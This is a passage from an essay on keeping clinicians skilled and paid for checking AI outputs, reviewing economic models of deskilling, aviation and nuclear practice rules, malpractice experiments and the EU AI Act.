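In Gan and Gan's model, skill is useful every day. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, study a firm that needs its workers' skill only when the AI fails. The workers are worse at the task than the AI, so the firm loses output whenever it routes work through them, but they gain skill for the times when they have to work alone. To keep a worker's skill constant, the firm has to involve her in this share of the work:

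share = erosion rate / (erosion rate + learning rate × AI's failure rate)

With an erosion rate of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.5, which the paper uses in some examples, the worker needs to do 57% of the work to maintain her skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 86% if it fails 10% of the time. This share rises as failures become rarer, but the firm then has less reason to let her do that much.

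The firm therefore invests less in skill when it expects the AI to become more reliable. If the AI only does better work when it functions, the firm's investment does not change. Gan and Gan find that a better checker reduces investment, because staff in their model also catch errors while it is working. A hospital can tell which model fits it better by measuring how many of a working AI's errors its clinicians catch.

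If workers cannot leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to learn and whose extra skill adds least to the wage bill. Competition for workers can reverse this pattern. In the model, every employer pays the same wage for the same skill, so firms attract people by offering jobs that build skill. Such jobs matter most to workers who are already almost as good as the AI, so these workers may get the most practice. If workers care little about learning, their freedom to move reduces investment in skill, because a firm may be paying for skill that another will use. In one numerical example, one of two identical firms involves its workers fully and the other does not involve them at all. The second firm earns more (7.73 per worker against 7.47) because it benefits from the skill that the first has built.

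Singh and colleagues report that their main results hold when firms can also offer bonuses. A more serious limit for medicine is that the model assumes anyone at or above the AI's level keeps her skill, so it cannot be used to predict whether experts who outperform their AI will get worse.

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, leave the decision to the workers. Each one chooses how much effort to make today without considering how this will affect her skill. Effort makes her more likely to improve, while skill fades at a constant rate. A better AI replaces some of her effort, so fewer people become skilled. This invented example follows the rules of the model:

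| AI | Novice's output | Expert's output | Share of experts in the long run | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14 | 50% | 12.0 |
| Moderate | 10 | 18 | 9% | 10.7 |
| Strong | 14 | 22 | 9% | 14.7 |

The moderate AI lowers average output because it leaves so few experts, although it does not reduce the output of either novices or experts. Novices can now produce 10 without effort, so they seldom improve. The strong AI raises output enough to make up for the missing experts. If skill faded a tenth as fast, half of the workers would still be experts after the firm introduced the moderate AI, and average output would rise from 13.6 to 14.0.

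Aouad and colleagues show that this kind of decline occurs only if skill fades fast enough and the AI slows the growth of skill by a larger percentage than it increases the extra output that skill brings. They expect this more often with advanced or newly learned skills than with basic ones, which fade little. The decline can occur even when workers plan ahead.

Output can fall even if nobody loses skill. When people decide how hard to work before they know whether the AI's output is any good, a more capable but equally unreliable AI can lead them to make too little effort when it fails. This problem disappears if they can judge the output perfectly before deciding. In a version of the model where skilled people judge the AI's output better than others, a population can split into two groups. The skilled work harder when the AI fails and so maintain their skill, while the less skilled rely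 on it too much and lose theirs. If that happened in medicine, experience could make checking easier for some clinicians while reliance on AI eroded the ability of others to check at all.

An employer who looks ahead can still choose a policy that ends in skill loss. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a decision-maker who weighs a worker's output now against the erosion of her skill. An online explainer, the University of Duisburg-Essen's *The Augmentation Trap Model*, gives the formula for output:

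output = (1 − u) × S + (α + βS − γu) × u

S is the worker's skill and u is the share of the task she delegates to the AI. The AI's benefit has a part that is the same for everyone (α) and a part that grows with skill (β), while γ makes further delegation less useful. To maximise today's output alone, the employer would set u at (α − (1 − β)S) / 2γ. If β is below 1, this share rises as skill falls, so each loss of skill makes it attractive to delegate more.

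An employer who also cares about later output has a reason to delegate less, but may still accept a lasting loss of skill in exchange for higher output in the meantime. *The Capability Transfer* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) calls this a trap when the worker ends up worse off over her lifetime than she would have been without AI. This can happen if the employer plans over a shorter period than the worker's career or ignores what her skill is worth to her. For example, a hospital might plan five years ahead while a young doctor has 30 years of work in front of her. Short-run output rises whenever the employer adopts the AI, so neither of them can use productivity figures to foresee the trap.

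Returning to work without AI may also be difficult. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which people imitate their more successful peers and lose skill as they rely on AI. A period of low AI prices can leave them dependent on it even after prices return to their earlier level, because they have become worse at working alone. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), this lock-in disappears if people keep enough of their skill through practice while they use AI. This supports starting practice early, although both results are theoretical and neither establishes how much practice a doctor would need.

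### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation set minimum requirements for practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for licensed reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, using a simulator where necessary.

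The minimum comes to 56 or 60 hours a quarter, which a full-time operator works anyway. It probably burdens most the licence holders who have moved into other jobs and have to return to the control room to keep their licence. The annual tests and simulator sessions take everyone away from normal work, but they are closer to what an operator needs in an emergency than another uneventful shift is.

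An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. The long-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles* met this requirement but flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Gan and Gan also cite research in which unused mental skills faded faster than physical ones. A rule that counts landings may therefore do little to preserve the skills that pilots lose soonest, such as working out the aircraft's position without a map display.

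In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration noted an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in their regular flights and training. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots who monitor automation stay proficient at flying by hand. The agency also had little means of finding out how often pilots flew by hand, so it could not tell whether its advice had led to more practice or better flying.

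Nuclear power and aviation have practice rules but provide little evidence of their effect. In observational studies, recent practice predicts pilots' manual skill, so requiring a minimum amount of practice is sensible, but the studies do not show where to set it. Gan and Gan suggest that other organisations copy the reactor rules by requiring a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests without the checker, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors that staff need to detect rather than on hours. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but it does not specify how those people should stay competent when the AI does the routine work.

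### What the medical proposals would cost

Singh and colleagues list several ways to keep clinicians in practice, citing a 2026 *JAMA* article by Keren, Desai and West. Hospitals could schedule AI-free sessions, require a minimum number of unaided cases before granting access to AI, grant access in stages, or have clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Singh and colleagues give no figures for what these measures cost or achieve, but results from screening and colonoscopy allow rough estimates.

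In an AI-free session, patients lose whatever benefit the AI would have added. If a screening programme with MASAI's results read a tenth of its examinations without AI, it would need about 88 more readings per 1,000 women and would find roughly one fewer cancer per 7,000 women screened.

Such sessions might not protect skill, either. The Polish endoscopists still did many colonoscopies without CADe, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If the cause was lower effort, just scheduling more days without the software might change little. Clinicians would at least need to find out afterwards what they had missed.

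Practising on old cases or simulators avoids the risk to patients. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But exercises may not reproduce the variety of routine work. Like courses on the AI, practice adds the most time per case for clinicians with few cases. For a clinician who sees 200 cases a year, an hour of practice a month adds 3.6 minutes per case, nearly all the time the invented clinic was willing to spend on checking.

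Requiring a minimum number of unaided cases disadvantages trainees' patients, who have the most to gain from AI. If a hospital made an endoscopist like the less experienced ones in the Norwegian trial do 300 colonoscopies before using CADe, she would find polyps of at least 5 mm in about 23 fewer patients than with CADe, at that group's detection rates. A supervisor could catch some of the missed polyps, but only by taking the time to watch.

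Programmers and school students did worse on tests after learning with AI, which provides some support for a minimum. But those experiments did not test whether people who get AI later keep the skill they learned without it. If skill fades by 10% per period without practice, more than half is gone after seven periods, so a requirement that applies only to beginners cannot maintain a reserve for long. Patients would give up less under staged access, because trainees could use AI for some tasks while they learned to do others alone. To plan the stages, a hospital would have to know which tasks build the skill it wants to keep.

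Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's output gives the clinician practice without denying the patient the AI's help. It takes more time when the AI would have let her work faster. For example, radiologists who read chest X-rays faster when the AI finds nothing abnormal would probably lose that saving if they had to reach a conclusion first. A screening programme like MASAI could keep most of its saving, which comes from using one reader instead of two. The experiments on cognitive forcing did not measure whether recording a judgement first preserves skill.

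A clinic could ask clinicians to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's output in a random tenth of cases. It would give up only about a tenth of the time saved, and every patient would still benefit from the AI. It is unclear whether this would be enough practice. Gan and Gan propose an experiment that could answer this question. Teams would receive an AI checker in random order and take regular tests without it. Randomly chosen teams would also get extra training, to find out whether it can replace the practice lost to the checker.

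## Who bears the burden

A positive net gain does not show who spends time checking AI outputs or who benefits. Suppose a dermatologist sees 20 patients a day for 15 minutes each and misdiagnoses 10% of them. Her hospital buys a classifier that also measures and describes each mole, which shortens the appointment to 12 minutes. The hospital uses the hour this saves each day to book five more patients. The dermatologist checks the classifier's outputs in the evening, at 3 minutes per patient, and nobody records this time. She also asks a colleague about two patients a day, which takes him 5 minutes per patient. She and the classifier together misdiagnose 6% of patients, while the classifier alone would misdiagnose 8%. The hospital earns $100 per patient and pays the developer $4 of it.

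| Party | Gains per day (invented figures) | Pays per day |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100 in fees | The classifier's running costs |
| Hospital | $500 from five more patients | $100 in fees |
| Dermatologist | Half a misdiagnosis fewer (1.5 instead of 2) | 75 unpaid minutes |
| Colleague | Nothing | 10 unpaid minutes |
| Patients | A 6% risk of misdiagnosis instead of 10% | Nothing, while she keeps checking |

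Each patient takes 15 minutes of the dermatologist's time, as before, plus 0.4 minutes of her colleague's. At a threshold rate of 0.005 errors per minute, the net gain over the dermatologist alone is 0.04 − 0.002 = 0.038 prevented errors per patient, which the hospital can report as a success. But the dermatologist gives up 75 minutes of her evening to make 0.5 fewer errors, so she is better off only if preventing one error is worth more than 150 minutes of her time. Some doctors would accept that trade, which may be why such arrangements last.

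If the clinician gets tired of checking and accepts every output unread, the burden shifts to patients, because misdiagnoses rise from 1.5 to 2 a day. She goes home on time, the hospital and the developer earn as much as before, and the recorded hours and patient numbers stay the same.

In *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, the doctors interviewed worried that pressure to be productive would lead to blind trust in AI, and one expected to stop checking altogether. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration*, which draws on a study of Danish hospitals, describes clinicians who pause, reorder their work and double-check AI outputs. Managers can mistake these safeguards for inefficiency and try to remove them.

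The developer has the most control over how long a check takes, but pays for none of that time. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in research, where an author structures an argument once and every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If a clearer display on the classifier saved each of 1,000 dermatologists a minute per patient, they would save about 417 hours a day in total. The developer has a commercial reason to build that display only if hospitals consider checking time when they choose a product.

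### What clinicians expect to answer for

In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians, from first-year residents to experienced clinicians. Each imagined being the senior doctor at a large hospital, choosing a drug dose with help from an AI tool. They thought aloud while looking at a mock-up of the tool inside a patient record, and explained what they expected each feature to do.

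The physicians considered themselves responsible for the outcome whatever the tool recommended, but they did not know how a court would treat their use of it. Doctors in the US already have to click to confirm that they have read certain drug warnings in electronic records, and the click becomes part of the medical record. The physicians were unsure whether opening an AI recommendation would count too, or whether a lawyer could use their feedback on it against them. One physician, worried about becoming liable for the tool's errors that they had failed to catch, would avoid the feedback button and email the medical director instead. Legal uncertainty could therefore keep the developer from getting the reports it needs to fix the tool.

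The physicians would protect themselves by checking more. They wanted to compare each recommendation with professional guidelines, published trials and hospital policy. Almost all would also consult a colleague and document the conversation, even if they felt confident or agreed with the AI. Part of the purpose of such a consultation is to provide evidence for a possible lawsuit, so it takes up the colleague's time even when it is unlikely to change the decision.

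Patients may not learn about any of this. One physician preferred not to mention the AI, for fear of looking no better than a computer. That fear has some basis, since many participants in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* worried that doctors would rely too heavily on AI and preferred systems with a smaller role in diagnosis.

Mansi and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and asked about an imaginary tool, so the interviews are more useful for understanding the physicians' concerns than for predicting their behaviour. Surveys suggest that concern varies widely. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* pooled four surveys and estimated that 38% of respondents worried about accountability for an AI's misdiagnosis, but the results of the individual surveys ranged from 12% to 85%. In a European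 survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share that responsibility.

In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argue that hospitals expect doctors to rely on AI to reduce errors while bearing responsibility for knowing when to override it. Myers calls this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden". According to Healthcare in Europe, they also warn that this expectation could increase burnout and even cause errors. They did not measure these effects, but the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues supports part of their argument, since even very experienced radiologists often failed to correct wrong suggestions.

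### How people judge a doctor who overrules the AI

Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because courts tend to favour standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults acting as jurors. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added German participants, including physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

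Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after her doctor chose a chemotherapy dose. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's recommendation | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
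|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The published article gives 60.07 where the table has 6.07, evidently a misprint.)

US adults rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI agreed with the dose given, whichever dose it was. For the two doses, the differences were 0.30 and 0.07 points among German adults and 0.24 and 0.76 among German physicians, although the 0.07 and the 0.24 could be due to chance. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not prevent doctors from using AI. The results are less encouraging for oversight, because every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who departed from the standard dose against the AI's advice. Hospitals keep a doctor in the team partly to make such judgements,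 for example when she notices something unusual about the patient.

The penalty is modest, since all the averages are above the midpoint of the scale. Participants did not hear competing experts or deliberate with other jurors. The experiment also did not test how they would judge a doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis without checking it, which is the mistake doctors are likely to make when they are not paid to check.

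Some people also blame the AI itself, which cannot be a defendant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 US adults to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the organisation that deployed the system, its user and the AI. About 36% of them gave the AI some of the fault. They then learned that the AI could not bear legal fault and divided the fault again among the other three. Some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

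In a hospital, the user would usually be the clinician and the victim would be the patient, though none of the four scenarios was a malpractice case. Under the most common US approach, a patient who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 injury loses $1,000 in compensation. Under contributory negligence, a stricter rule that a few states keep, the same patient receives nothing.

### What the law assigns

Medical law has traditionally made clinicians liable for diagnostic errors, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* explains, and AI makes it harder to establish whose mistake caused the harm. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* describes how European law separates a radiologist's negligence from defects in medical equipment. To hold the radiologist liable, a patient has to show harm, a causal link and fault, but liability for defective equipment does not require fault.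 If a classifier misses a melanoma and the dermatologist agrees with it, a court may have to decide whether the software was defective, the dermatologist was careless, or both.

The EU's AI Act sets duties intended to prevent the harm, but it does not settle who compensates the patient. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 adds a duty to assign overseers who have competence, training, authority and support.

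Neither duty applies yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists individually, such as triage of emergency patients. The later date is for AI in products that already need safety approval, including medical devices, so it is more relevant to most diagnostic software.

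The Act does not require overseers to handle a minimum number of cases without the AI to stay competent, or to be tested regularly without it, and it sets no time allowance for each check. A hospital could interpret "support" in Article 26 as paid checking time, but the article does not say so.

Competent people may also fail to notice that an AI is malfunctioning. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants worked through four blocks of cases with a diagnostic AI that became less reliable. Afterwards, only six reported noticing the decline, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system. Participants who first made a diagnosis alone became less confident in their own diagnoses as the AI got worse, although their unaided performance did not decline. A hospital that depends on its clinicians to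 notice a failing system may therefore find out late, and the clinicians may start to doubt judgements that are still sound.

### Verification as the scarce input

If checking is so important, the people who do it might expect to become more valuable. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict something like this for the whole economy. They argue that AI is making work cheap to produce, so the limit on useful output becomes the human time available to verify it. Their model compares two costs for each task:

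cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth is known / expert's experience

More computing power lowers the first cost but not the second. Experience makes checking faster, but it also raises wages. If an expert has twice a colleague's experience and earns three times the wage, a check takes her half the time but costs 1.5 times as much. Waiting for the truth is expensive in the model because the expert remains liable in the meantime. If a dermatologist removes a mole, a pathologist can settle the diagnosis within days, but if the dermatologist leaves it in place, a mistake may take years to surface.

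Some tasks cost less to do with an AI than with a worker, but the firm can't afford to check the results. Catalini and colleagues call these tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone". Firms still have a reason to automate them, because they keep the savings while other people bear many of the hidden errors.

The value then moves to those who can guarantee a result. Catalini and colleagues expect customers to pay for experts who check the work and accept liability, for trustworthy records of correct answers, and for companies that sell insured outcomes instead of software. For example, a vendor might sell hospitals a diagnosis and promise compensation if it is wrong. But scarcity alone does not ensure that the person who checks gets paid. The dermatologist already guarantees 25 diagnoses a day with her licence and charges nothing extra. To benefit, she would need to be able to refuse the unpaid work or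 move to a hospital that pays for it.

Catalini and colleagues assume that human checking cannot grow as fast as AI output, and that people gain expertise mainly by doing the work. They therefore expect a shortage of future experts as AI takes over the routine tasks on which juniors learn, though they think AI-based practice could replace some of that training. They also assume that using one AI to check another creates false confidence, because both are likely to miss the same errors. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate either cost for medicine.

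The model's definition of verification is its weakest point. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass an automatic test, it counts as production in the model instead of verification. Verification then includes only checks that are hard to automate, so it can stay scarce in the model even while a hospital's total checking time falls. In both the MASAI trial and the software company that He and colleagues studied, machines took over checking from people without a measured loss of quality. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), which also treats verification as a limit on the use of AI agents, accepts that better evaluation tools should weaken this limit if the difficulty comes only from underinvestment in them.

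Catalini and colleagues could reply that the remaining checks matter most because they cover cases that nobody thought to test for. This is plausible in medicine, where a rare disease can kill. Researchers would need to measure how much human checking remains and how many serious errors escape it, since neither can be derived from the model.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents a model in which firms left to themselves do not necessarily spend too little on verification. But when AI failures create a risk that all firms share, moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification makes society better off in the model. Hospitals that use the same classifier share such a risk, since one flaw can affect all of them at once.

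### Whom each remedy charges

| Remedy | Who pays | Who benefits first |
|---|---|---|
| Paid checking time | The hospital | The clinician and her colleagues |
| Vendor liability | The developer, then hospitals through higher prices | Injured patients |
| Shared audit | All the hospitals that use the system, or its developer | The staff who would otherwise repeat the audit |
| Proportionality rule | Whoever wants a large burden for a small gain | Whoever would have carried the burden |

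The most direct remedy is to pay for checking time. At $2 a minute, the invented hospital would pay $170 a day for the 85 minutes that the dermatologist and her colleague now spend on it, and would still keep $230 of the $400 left after the developer's fees. Instead, it could move the checking back into the working day and return to 20 patients. The classifier would then cost $100 a day, $80 in fees and $20 for the colleague's time, and would prevent 0.8 misdiagnoses a day, at $125 each. That is cheap by most standards, but the hospital would lose the extra income that may have been its reason for buying the classifier.

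Paying clinicians for their time does not guarantee their attention, particularly if a reliable AI makes it hard to stay vigilant. INSEAD Knowledge recommends judging clinicians by the quality of their decisions, including sensible overrides, instead of by their output. This would at least stop penalising a dermatologist for spending time on a doubtful case.

Vendor liability makes the party with the most control over the software pay for its errors, and gives that party a reason to make errors easier to find. Compensation may cost vendors far more than they now earn. If half of the 1.5 daily misdiagnoses came from the classifier and each of those led to $2,000 in compensation, the vendor would owe $1,500 a day, 15 times its daily fees. The amount would be lower if few patients made claims. A vendor could protect itself by instructing dermatologists to verify every output, which would make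 it easier to blame them for any error they missed.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow rule under which an injured person could recover full compensation from any one organisation or user that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. It would then matter less if jurors shifted the AI's share of the blame to a user who cannot pay. The rule would protect patients more than it protects clinicians, because a careless clinician could have to pay the hospital's or the vendor's share as well.

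A shared audit reduces the total burden as well as moving it. At 10 minutes per case, the 352-case audit in Lijo's example would take about 59 hours. If 50 hospitals each do their own, they spend more than 2,900 hours in total. If they split one audit equally, each spends about 70 minutes. Each hospital still has to test the system on some of its own patients, who may differ from those in the audit, and the hospitals have to repeat the joint audit after an update. Several physicians whom Mansi and colleagues interviewed would want to know the auditor's qualifications before relying on the result.

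Ferrario and colleagues propose that policymakers ensure the gains from human-AI interaction are proportionate to the mental and institutional burdens of sustaining them. Where the gain is small or fragile, they recommend limiting the system to fewer uses and requiring stronger oversight. Limiting its use fits this principle, but stronger oversight could conflict with it by adding work where there is least to gain, unless someone other than the clinician does that work.

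The invented hospital would satisfy the rule if it compared only the total gain with the total burden. Comparing the dermatologist's 75 minutes of checking with the hospital's $400 gain shows the imbalance. To make that comparison, the hospital has to start recording her checking time, but it has little reason to do so voluntarily because leaving that time out makes the classifier look more productive.
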